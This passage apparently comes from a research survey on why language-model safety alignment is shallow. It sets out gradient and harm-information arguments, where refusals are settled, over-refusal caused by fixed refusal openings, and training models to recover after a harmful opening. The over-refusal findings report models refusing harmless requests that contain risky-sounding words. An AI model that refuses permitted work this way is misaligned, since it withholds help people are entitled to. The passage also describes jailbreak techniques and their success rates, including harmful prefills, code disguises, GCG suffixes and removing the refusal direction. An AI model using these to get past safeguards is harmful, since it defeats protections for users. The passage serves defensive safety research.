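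Young replaces Harm with its expected value plus all the changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, and multiplies out. The expected value is a constant, so its products with the score functions average to zero. Every other product pairs the change at some position s with the score function at some position t. If s comes before t, the change has already happened when the model chooses token t, so it only multiplies something that averages to zero. If s comes after t, the change itself averages to zero whatever token t was. Only the products with s = t remain, which gives

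∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇log P(yₜ | prefix) ) ].

The covariance is over the possible choices of token t, and the outer average is over the prefixes the model writes. Training therefore affects a position only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. A better critic can make the update less noisy, but it can't create a signal at positions where every token leads to the same expected harm.

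Suppose the first k tokens fully determine how harmful the response will be. At any later position, hₜ is the same whichever token the model chooses. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so these positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Young calls the smallest such k the *harm horizon*. Beyond it, only the KL term affects training, and that term penalises changes from the base model's behaviour.

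### Harm information in the fake-reviews example

Young measures how much each position matters by its *harm information*,

Iₜ = E[Δₜ²],

which is the average squared change in expected harm. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information of all positions adds up to the variance of the final harm score. For the fake-reviews prompt, where 30% of responses are unacceptable, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

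| Step | Calculation | Harm information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal or begins to comply | 0.6 × 0.28² + 0.4 × 0.42² | 0.118 | 56% |
| Having begun to comply, turns back or carries on | 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.63² + 0.9 × 0.07²) | 0.018 | 8% |
| Everything after that | 0.210 − 0.118 − 0.018 | 0.075 | 36% |

The factor of 0.4 in the second row is the chance that the model begins to comply. Without it, the figure would be 0.044. The 0.075 in the last row comes mostly from responses that carry on, because about a fifth of those still end acceptably. Divided equally among 300 tokens, it would be only 0.00025 per token.

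When a step has two options and the only adjustable quantity is the log-odds between them, the size of the gradient is the chance of reaching the step, times the product of the two options' probabilities, times the difference in their expected harm. This is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.168 at the opening and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.025 at the later turn, so the gradient is almost seven times as large at the opening.

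As the model learns to refuse at the opening, it gets less training signal for turning back later. If training raises the share of opening refusals from 60% to 99%, only 1% of responses reach the later choice, and its harm information falls from 0.018 to 0.0004. Turning back would still be just as useful in a response that had begun to comply, but the model gets very little training in it, as Qi and colleagues suspected.

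### A weak signal rather than none

The zero-gradient result holds only if the prefix completely determines the harm score. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so the condition fails if any continuation would change that score. In the fake-reviews example, even an opening refusal leaves the value at 0.98 rather than 1, and no position before the end is strictly past the harm horizon.

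For these ordinary cases, Young proves an upper limit on the gradient:

‖Gₜ‖² ≤ Iₜ × F,

where Gₜ is the contribution from position t and F limits how strongly the token probabilities can respond to changes in the weights. The gradient can therefore shrink as slowly as the square root of harm information. With the same F, a position with 1% of the opening's harm information could still have up to 10% of its limit.

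A late refusal would achieve nothing if the text so far had already determined how harmful the response would be. So when a late refusal can still reduce the harm, the outcome is not yet determined, and training has some signal for teaching the model to refuse.

Young's theorems support the claim that standard objectives give models little incentive to learn to recover late in a response, and less as early refusals become more reliable. This is weaker than Young's conclusion that these objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well developers optimise them, but it is still a good reason to change what the model trains on. Qi and colleagues train on examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, and Young proposes a penalty for failing to recover.

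Young also shows that the KL divergence at position t is at most on the order of c² × Iₜ, which would explain the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured. The proof assumes that c is small and that each position has its own adjustable parameters. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so changing the opening can also change later predictions. Young addresses this case in an appendix and predicts that the later changes will be by-products that make the model no more likely to recover than its base model. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because learning to write "I cannot" at the start could also make the phrase more likely later. Comparing how often the aligned and base models recover at later positions would test the prediction.

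### Two rival explanations

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use *autoregressive consistency* to mean a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. Formally, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε.

In supervised fine-tuning, the training signal on a token's logit, the raw number the model converts to a probability, is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The signal is 0.95 for a token at 5% but only 0.01 for one at 99%. If the base model can already finish a refusal with near certainty, almost all the learning happens in the opening tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that this persists over many updates if the learning rate is small enough, because each update leaves the later predictions nearly as confident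 as before. They extend the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of this idea. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability that two base models gave the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, but levelled off at around 0.5. The average push is therefore also about 0.5, which is far from zero. Their remarks on the 0.5 figure suggest that many of these later updates may only shift the choice between equivalent phrasings, which would have little effect on whether the response refuses.

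Consistency also explains only part of the problem, because it concerns the later tokens of a refusal. The danger is in what the model writes after a harmful opening, and ordinary refusal examples don't contain one. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on complete refusals mixed with general instructions, but prefills still produced harmful responses 75% to 84% of the time, depending on the prefill's length. They also found that supplied text could turn a response harmful after it had begun as a refusal, which is further evidence that an opening refusal doesn't settle the outcome in Young's strict sense.

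Bach and colleagues attribute this to incomplete learning. They argue that early tokens receive more learning signal because they influence every later prediction, and so many parts of the loss. Safety training therefore starts to change the later positions but doesn't finish. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a KL divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones.

It isn't clear why the signal should weaken so much with position. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. Bach and colleagues count *base-favoured tokens*, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model, as a sign of unfinished learning. But whenever two probability distributions differ, each must be higher somewhere, so such tokens would exist even after perfect training.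 The counts were also highest at the start of the response, where training had changed the model most. Most of the base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

Their follow-up experiment is more persuasive. At each generation step, they penalised tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between its logits and the aligned model's. After four-token prefills, the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general test scores moved by about a point or less, although one on toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Exaggerating the difference between the two models made responses safer even after a bad opening, so the difference must still have contained useful safety information there. This counts against the view that everything beyond the opening is a by-product. However, four tokens is still close to the start of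 a response, so the result is weaker evidence about much later positions.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before a token that marks its decision. The KL divergence between versions with and without safety alignment spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. If position alone caused shallow alignment, the divergence would have been largest at the first tokens. The result fits much better with Young's account, in which the changes follow information about harm and so should move when the decision moves. It also fits autoregressive consistency, since a model is likely to be least certain just before it decides.

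High divergence late in a response is harder to interpret. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety, produces high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts. Its developers take this as evidence of deep alignment, but Young's analysis of shared weights shows that a model's predictions can change without the model becoming better able to recover.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against Young's strong conclusion. It compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also resisted prefills better. Both versions used the DPO objective, so better training on a standard objective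 can deepen alignment.

DPO may be able to do this because of how it treats rejected responses. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(r) / π_ref(r)) − log(π(h) / π_ref(h)) ] ),

where r is the preferred response, h is the rejected one and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so every token of the rejected response gets a push downwards with the same weight, including those past any harm horizon. Young's gradient theorem describes responses that the model samples for itself, and a model that nearly always refuses would hardly ever sample these tokens. Making one harmful wording less likely doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse instead of finding another, which is why the better resistance to prefills is the more important result.

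### Preferences show up early in the data

The early concentration also appears outside safety. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated both responses in each preference pair and trained reward models on what remained. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on a standard test of reward models.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork data | UltraFeedback data | RLHFlow data |
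|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 |

Training on half of each response matched or nearly matched the overall accuracy of training on full responses, and exceeded it with the RLHFlow data. Some categories changed much more than the overall figure. With 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%. Accuracy on safety fell only slightly with that dataset, from 82.2% with full responses to 80.3% with a quarter of each. With the other two datasets, the same cut lowered safety accuracy by about 6.5 points.

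DPO gave similar results. A Llama model trained on the full Skywork responses won 24.9% of comparisons against a standard opponent, after adjustment for length. When trained on only the first half of each response, it won 25.2%. When trained on only the first quarter, it won 21.1%, slightly less than the 21.5% it had won before DPO. On ordinary instructions, another DPO-trained model also differed most from its reference model at the early tokens.

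If the better response is usually recognisable early, a training method gains less from learning what distinguishes good endings from bad ones. But half a response, which is 200 tokens in a 400-token answer, is much more than the few tokens that matter most for refusals. The finding also depends on the responses in the dataset, where good openings tend to lead to good endings. A prefill breaks that link, because the model may have to continue from an opening that would almost never precede the ending it ought to write.

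### Fixed openings and false refusals

A model that decides in its first few words can also more easily refuse requests it should answer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the wording of training refusals affects this over-refusal, which they call false refusal. They split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers.

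The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless prompts that contain suspicious-looking words, and how often they complied with harmful requests in two tests.

| Form of the training refusals | Llama: harmless prompts answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless prompts answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then explanation | 40% | 2% and 2% | 52% | 1% and 0% |
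| Statement in the middle | 55% | 3% and 3% | 57% | 3% and 2% |
| Statement at the end | 56% | 2% and 4% | 60% | 3% and 2% |
| Statement only | 46% | 3% and 2% | 55% | 5% and 1% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 2% and 6% | 76% | 4% and 6% |

Moving the refusal statement away from the start helped both models, and removing it helped more. One possible reason is that a model has to identify a harm to explain a refusal. It can write "Sorry, but I can't" after any prompt containing the word "shoot", but it is harder to describe the danger in a request for good places to shoot photos.

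Much of the problem seems to come from using the same opening every time, even if it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, the Llama model answered only 45% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40% with a refusal statement and 65% with the explanation alone. Replacing the single refusal statement with 15 different wordings raised the rate from 40% to 55%. The model may learn to associate certain words in a prompt with a fixed opening and, once it has written that opening, continue with the rest of the refusal.

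An analysis of individual words in the prompts supports this. Kim and Kim measured how uncertain the Llama model was about its first token and which prompt words affected that uncertainty most. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 99% of the harmless prompts they inspected from one test set. After training with opening statements, the most influential words were relevant in only 9% of prompts, risky-sounding in 61%, and had little meaning in the remaining 30%.

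The researchers also added the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, down from 88%, while models trained with other keywords answered 88% to 90%. The evidence for "money" is weaker because the rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword, but also fell to 42% with each of the other four keywords. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

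Dropping the statement made the models slightly less safe. On one of the two tests of direct harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from 0% to 6% for the Mistral model. On four sets of prompts that include attempts to get around safety training, average compliance was about the same with and without the statement, at 21% and 20% for Llama and 16% and 15% for Mistral. Explanations that named the specific danger in each request reduced false refusals further. With these explanations, the Llama model answered 75% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful ones.

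## Where in a response models decide to refuse

A refusal may be predictable well before its first words appear. It is *predictable* once someone can forecast it from the prefix, or from the model's internal activity as it reads the prefix. It is *settled* at the point of commitment, when nearly all continuations end in a refusal. It is *written* when its words appear in the response.

In the fake-reviews example, the model opens with a refusal 60% of the time. Someone who knew the model perfectly could predict that rate from the prompt, but not whether a particular response would be a refusal. That is decided when the model samples its opening words, which is also where any refusal appears. For a more blatant request, the same model might refuse 999 times in 1,000, so the outcome would be practically settled before the response began.

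### Models that answer directly

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* measured how well a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt predicts a refusal. It covered seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, none of which reasoned before answering. For each model, the researchers trained a logistic regression on this activity for 1,000 prompts, labelled by whether the model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

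On 500 other prompts, the regression's AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 for every model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test was fairly easy because the prompts were plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, and a readout could rank most of them correctly just by recognising harm. The researchers also used the same prompts to choose which layer of each model to read, which may have raised the figures slightly.

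Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the prompt fully determines whether the model refuses. Under ordinary sampling, the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one sample and an answer in another. How much the outcome varies depends partly on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises. On prompts that it refused under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 98.5% to 99.7% of the time at temperature 1, depending on the test set, and about 92% of the time at temperature 2. Across all seven models at temperature 2, between 14.5% and 38% of the greedily refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

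Sampling changes the wording of a refusal more readily than the decision to refuse. With greedy decoding on the harmful prompts of one test set, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about 93% were still refusals.

The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, to find where in the network the wording of a refusal forms. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" first became the top prediction at block 22 or 23 of 28, and they conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. However, their readout for this model was at layer 22. Its accuracy shows that the refusal was predictable before the model wrote anything, but not that it was predictable much earlier in the network than the word "sorry".

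Late refusals were rare in these tests. The method's main detector has the model generate text greedily, compares it with a list of known refusal openings, and stops as soon as the text no longer matches any of them. It missed 2.5% to 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals began by complying. Most of the others deflected, pushed back or used refusal wording that wasn't on the list.

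The 4.3% is a share of only the refusals that the detector missed. The detector would miss almost any refusal that begins by complying, so multiplying 4.3% by the detector's miss rate gives a rough estimate of the share of all refusals that begin this way. At a miss rate of 8%, close to the average for the seven models, the estimate is 0.043 × 0.08 = 0.0034, or about one refusal in 300. The share could be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers cut responses off at 128 tokens and mostly used plain requests.

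Models also refused less consistently on prompts where the detector had missed the refusal. Depending on the model, 21% to 40% of new responses sampled for those prompts at temperature 2 were not refusals, compared with an average of about 8% for all prompts refused under greedy decoding. Models may use their stock phrases mainly for the requests they are most certain to refuse.

Harm is harder to detect at the end of a prompt when the request is disguised. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Bleeding Pathways*, rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, then disguised both in the same ways, such as by hiding the request in a programming task. At the last prompt token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were plain, but with only about 80% accuracy when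 they were disguised.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) found that some evidence of harm missing at the last token is present earlier in the prompt. It tested disguised prompts that a classifier had missed at that token, locating the original request inside them where possible. In the cases recovered this way, the same classifier detected harm at the request's own tokens.

Both studies tested whether a classifier could recognise a harmful request, not whether it could predict a refusal. If disguising a harmful request works, the model complies. A readout trained on refusals might correctly predict that compliance even when a harm classifier fails to recognise the request as harmful.

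### Models that reason first

Reasoning models work through a request in a chain of thought before giving their final answer, so they have more places to settle on a refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and then five final answers from each chain. An automatic evaluator that saw only the prompt and the answer scored compliance from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help).

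If the prompt alone settles the outcome, all 25 answers should score about the same. If the reasoning settles it, answers that follow the same chain of reasoning should agree, while answers from different chains may not. For example, if one chain always leads to a 0 and another always leads to a 1, the standard deviation of the scores is 0 within each chain and 0.5 overall. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost always settled by the end of the reasoning.

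Many prompts led to a refusal whichever chain the model wrote. By the definition above, those refusals were settled at the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the model may still have worked out during the reasoning that it should refuse, but in that case every chain reached the same conclusion.

To find where the outcome settles on other prompts, the researchers split each chain into sentences. They started from the prompt alone, then added one sentence at a time, and from each of these prefixes had the model finish both the reasoning and the answer ten times. The average of the ten scores is a rollout estimate of the prefix's value, with compliance as the score. If v is that value and every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the scores is

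√( v(1 − v) ),

which is 0.5 when v is 0.5 and 0 when v is 0 or 1. A fall towards 0 therefore marks commitment. With only ten rollouts per prefix, the average over many prompts is more reliable than the curve for a single chain.

The researchers applied this method only to prompts where the standard deviation of the scores was at least 0.43 given the prompt alone and averaged at most 0.03 once the chain was fixed. With scores of 0 or 1, the first condition means the model complied with each prompt roughly 25% to 75% of the time. This selection guarantees that the standard deviation starts high and ends low, so the new information is how it falls between those points.

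Across 32 such prompts per model, the spread in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B dropped sharply near the start of the reasoning, in many cases after only one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain of reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the effect of the first sentence directly by supplying different opening sentences for the response to a single prompt, which asked the model to educate someone on identity theft with stolen credit cards. They sampled 15 completions after each opening sentence and repeated the test on a Qwen-based model. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that developers had trained them to imitate that larger model's outputs. The table shows the average compliance score after each opening sentence, identified by its key words.

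| Key words in the first sentence of reasoning | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "really concerning question where someone is asking" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

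The sentences that mention a person asking led mostly to refusals, while those that treat identity theft as something the model itself is trying to understand led mostly to compliance. The third sentence shows that other factors matter too. The Qwen-based model gave similar results, so both models may have learned these associations from their shared teacher.

Differences in training could explain why GPT-OSS-20B settles more slowly. Its developers trained it to recall and reason about safety policies before answering, while the distilled models learned by imitation and have no documented safety training of their own. The comparison can't show that this is the cause, because the models also differ in size, design and other training. GPT-OSS-20B also refuses so often that the prompts on which it wavers may be unusual.

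### The first word of the reasoning

In the distilled models, the first word of the reasoning is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses from two of these models to harmful requests. The great majority began with affirmative words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

The same study identified directions of internal activity linked to refusal in ordinary chat models, then measured how strongly the activity of related reasoning models pointed the same way. This refusal signal partly followed the chat counterpart's while the reasoning model processed the prompt, but fell sharply at the first token it generated. On 100 harmful prompts, the gap between the two signals widened at that token by 189% of their average size for the Llama pair, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen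 pair and 20% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

Yang and colleagues call this a collapse of refusal. But at that position a chat model is about to write its refusal, whereas a reasoning model is only starting its reasoning. A weaker refusal signal there could be partly due to this difference in format, and on its own it is poor evidence of how the response will end.

Their tests of different openings provide stronger evidence. When they forced the reasoning to start with a single safety-related token such as "Safety", the rate of harmful responses on one test set fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. Longer openings, up to the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", were not consistently better. That phrase also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 5.2% to 22.4% and from 13.2% to 38.0%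 respectively.

An opening word can have a large potential effect without explaining why one ordinary response refuses and another complies. If a model begins with "Okay" almost every time, the prompt's estimated value already includes the effect of that word, so the word's advantage is close to zero. "Safety" has a large advantage in avoiding harm, but the model almost never chooses it. All five sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested began with "Okay, so", and the outcomes diverged only after that.

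Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to go at the start of the reasoning, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It reduced the Llama-based model's harmful responses from 37.4% to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%. The token at the start of the reasoning was less effective against disguised requests, reducing harmful responses on one set from 50.8% to 23.2%. The researchers think this is because disguises interfere earlier, when the model assesses whether the request is harmful.

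### Detecting harm and writing the refusal

A model can detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a less widely used language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) investigates whether the model fails to detect the harm in these cases or detects it and doesn't act on it. The paper studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

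Researchers compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in English and five Indian languages. At layer 11 of 18, in the middle of the network, the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of request pointed in nearly the same direction in every language. The cosine similarity between English and the other languages was about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The model detected harm clearly in all six languages, though somewhat more strongly in English.

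The activity that separated refusals from compliant responses was almost unrelated to this harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. It also appeared much later in the network, growing in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer before the output.

Kompella and Mahajan then tested whether detection could cause a refusal. They added the harm direction at layer 10 to the model's activity at every token as it wrote. This turned 65% of its compliant responses to harmful requests into refusals (uncertainty range 50% to 78%), compared with 4% of its responses to harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the responses to harmful requests. The intervention worked well at layers 5 to 10 and much less well from layer 12 onwards, which suggests that the information has to enter before the later layers turn it into words.

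Adding the direction during a single pass raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.7 at layer 10, but the increase was gone by the output. The researchers conclude that a refusal builds up over many tokens. The contrast between the two tests suggests this, but they measured different things. At the output, a refusal word had a log-probability of about −38 with or without the added direction, so an immediate refusal was practically impossible either way. Adding the direction in that single pass might still have changed the later reasoning, which this measurement wouldn't have detected.

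In the last layer, the researchers found components that push towards refusal and others that push against it. Halving the output of the attention component that pushes against refusal turned 54% of compliant responses to harmful requests into refusals. Fluency fell only slightly, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had similar opposing components, but the researchers ran it without reasoning and didn't test whether its refusals also build up over many tokens.

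### What a model registers once it is complying

If detecting harm and refusing are separate, a model might continue a harmful answer while still detecting that it is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the assistant header, a short marker that chat software places between the user's message and the model's response. Safety training teaches models to refuse immediately after this marker, so the study inserted it again in the middle of harmful responses to see whether the model would then refuse.

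They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, and its harmful responses averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models' responses with the beginnings of these responses and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. When the header was inserted again and the model had up to 20 more tokens to respond, it refused between 79% and 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but with the header it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token prefill.

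Inserting the header creates a new prefix that puts the model back at the beginning of a turn, where its safety training is strongest. Without the header, the model almost always continues, so the value of the original prefix is still low and these results don't mean that the original responses were likely to recover.

The header also made harm easier to detect from the model's internal activity. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations and inserted the header every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each response. A linear classifier using the activity at the header was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, across several families of models. Classifiers using the activity at the latest token of the response were less accurate at every layer. In two-dimensional maps of the activity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless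 responses moved further apart at the header as the responses grew longer, but became more mixed at the latest token.

Sometimes the classifier detected harm even when the header didn't restore a refusal. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the header restored fewer refusals than in better-aligned models, yet the classifier still flagged nearly all the harmful responses. In a Gemma-2-9B model fine-tuned on harmful examples, it still flagged about 90% of harmful prefills. Suspicious wording alone rarely triggered the classifier, which flagged only 0.4% of responses to a set of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

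The *Bleeding Pathways* study appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected harmful responses that Llama models wrote under three kinds of disguised prompt. They also used the same disguises on harmless versions of the requests and kept the responses that a safety classifier judged harmless. They then trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and token position to distinguish the two sets. Once the responses reached the harmful details, the linear classifiers became less accurate as more tokens followed. Those details began after about 16 tokens with one disguise, 44 with another and 187 with the programming disguise, where responses start with a long stretch of ordinary code.

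In the published version, Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that models lose their ability to tell harmful from safe outputs as they write, and so have to judge requests early. *JailbreakLens* (2024) had described a related pattern in Llama-2-7B. Under some disguised prompts, a refusal signal was active at the beginning, but either the model bypassed it at once or it weakened gradually during the response.

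Both findings can be right because they mostly concern different positions. Both studies found that harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart at the latest token of the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that the information distinguishing them is still available and becomes clear at an inserted header. In a transformer, each new token can draw on stored activity from all the earlier ones. The activity at the latest token is mainly used to predict the next word, and in the middle of a numbered list that prediction may be much the same whether the list is harmful or not. At the header, the model has to begin a new response, so the harmfulness of the whole conversation matters more.

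The results best fit a model that keeps information about harm in its context but doesn't use it to change what it writes. The broader claim in *Bleeding Pathways*, that models lose the ability to tell the difference, is therefore too strong. It would also be too strong to claim that models' awareness of harm affects what they write next, because without the header they rarely stop.

The two studies differ in design, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from position alone. *Bleeding Pathways* compared harmful responses with closely matched harmless ones, which are much harder to tell apart than two general collections of conversations. It also had at most 520 harmful requests for each disguise, while the other study trained on 600,000 sampled positions. Separate classifiers for each position may have become less accurate partly because responses vary more in wording as they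 get longer. Reading both the latest token and an inserted header in the same matched conversations would show how much position matters.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained models to keep harmful and harmless activity apart during a response. They gave the model a harmful request and the opening of a harmful answer, then trained its internal activity to move towards that of a safe, relevant answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this made harmful and harmless responses easier to separate at later tokens. The success rate of the programming disguise fell from 89.8% to 0%, and that of an attack that optimises the prompt automatically fell from 94.6% to 6.0%. Without the part of the training that acted on the harmful opening, the responses were harder to separate and the programming disguise succeeded 86% of the time. These results link separability at later tokens to a model's ability to change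 course, although the training could have improved both without one causing the other.

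## Training models to refuse after they have begun to comply

A model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little practice at refusing partway through a response, because it rarely begins to comply. Most remedies that researchers have tried since 2024 therefore start the model from a partial response that already complies and reward it for switching to a refusal. If the training software supplies the compliant opening in the fake-reviews example, the model has to choose between refusing and continuing every time.

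Supplying the compliant opening also avoids the risk of rewarding it along with the recovery. The training software can leave the opening's tokens out of the update, so the model practises recovering without learning to begin by complying. The aim is for the model to switch to refusing on its own, without the inserted header that restored refusals in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

### Recovery examples and the recovery penalty

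Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed the simplest version in 2024. Each of their safety-recovery examples joins a harmful request, the first tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The model learns to predict the refusal but not the harmful tokens before it. For the fake-reviews request, an example might begin "Sure, here are five reviews: 1. The best pasta" and continue "I can't help with fake reviews." The full loss is

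α × E[ −log π(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π(good answer | request) ],

where a good answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and help if it isn't. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives recovery a fifth of the weight and ordinary examples the rest.

Young turns the idea into a penalty. It uses a set R of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" or the first token of "I cannot", and charges the model for the chance that its next token is not one of them:

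μ × E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − P(token t is in R | prefix)) ].

The average covers harmful prefixes supplied by the developer, not responses sampled from the model. μ sets the size of the penalty, and a γ below 1 makes it shrink over the course of the response. Young adds the penalty to the usual objective of low expected harm and a small KL divergence from the base model. Because the penalty rewards recovery tokens directly, it provides a training signal even past the harm horizon, where expected harm provides none.

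At those later positions, the best compromise between the penalty and the KL term has an exact solution. It multiplies the base model's probability for every recovery token by the same factor and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model's chance of a recovery token is p₀, the new chance p satisfies

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = log[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] + μγᵗ⁻¹.

The penalty therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a recovery token, whatever the base chance was. Suppose the base chance is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the chance to 60%. If the shift decays by a factor of 0.99 per token, it shrinks to 1.83 after about 100 tokens, and the chance falls to 6% per token. The model would still have roughly even odds of producing a recovery token within the next dozen tokens.

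With γ = 1, the chance would stay at 60% throughout, but the KL divergence would be 2.1 at every position, rather than the 0.06 at the later position in the decaying version. Young sees this as a trade-off between deep alignment and keeping the base model's abilities. The size of the shift also depends on the base model. If the base model's chance of a recovery token deep in a harmful answer is one in a million, reaching 60% takes a shift of about 14.

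This result is a theorem about an ideal model that has not yet been tested in experiments, and it leaves two practical problems open. First, a model can produce a recovery token such as "I" without recovering, since "I" can begin almost any sentence. Second, the penalty covers only harmful prefixes, so only the KL term discourages the model from breaking off harmless answers. Young adds that stopping midway can be worse than finishing the response and providing context.

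### What recovery examples leave open

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training on recovery examples with ordinary refusal training on the same data. They also tested their own method, DeepRefusal, which adds a second kind of bad starting point. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The GCG attack automatically optimises a string of characters at the end of the prompt. In the last row, the attacker removes the direction in the model's internal activity most closely linked to refusal.

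| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With recovery examples | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefill | 86.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| GCG | 24.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 |

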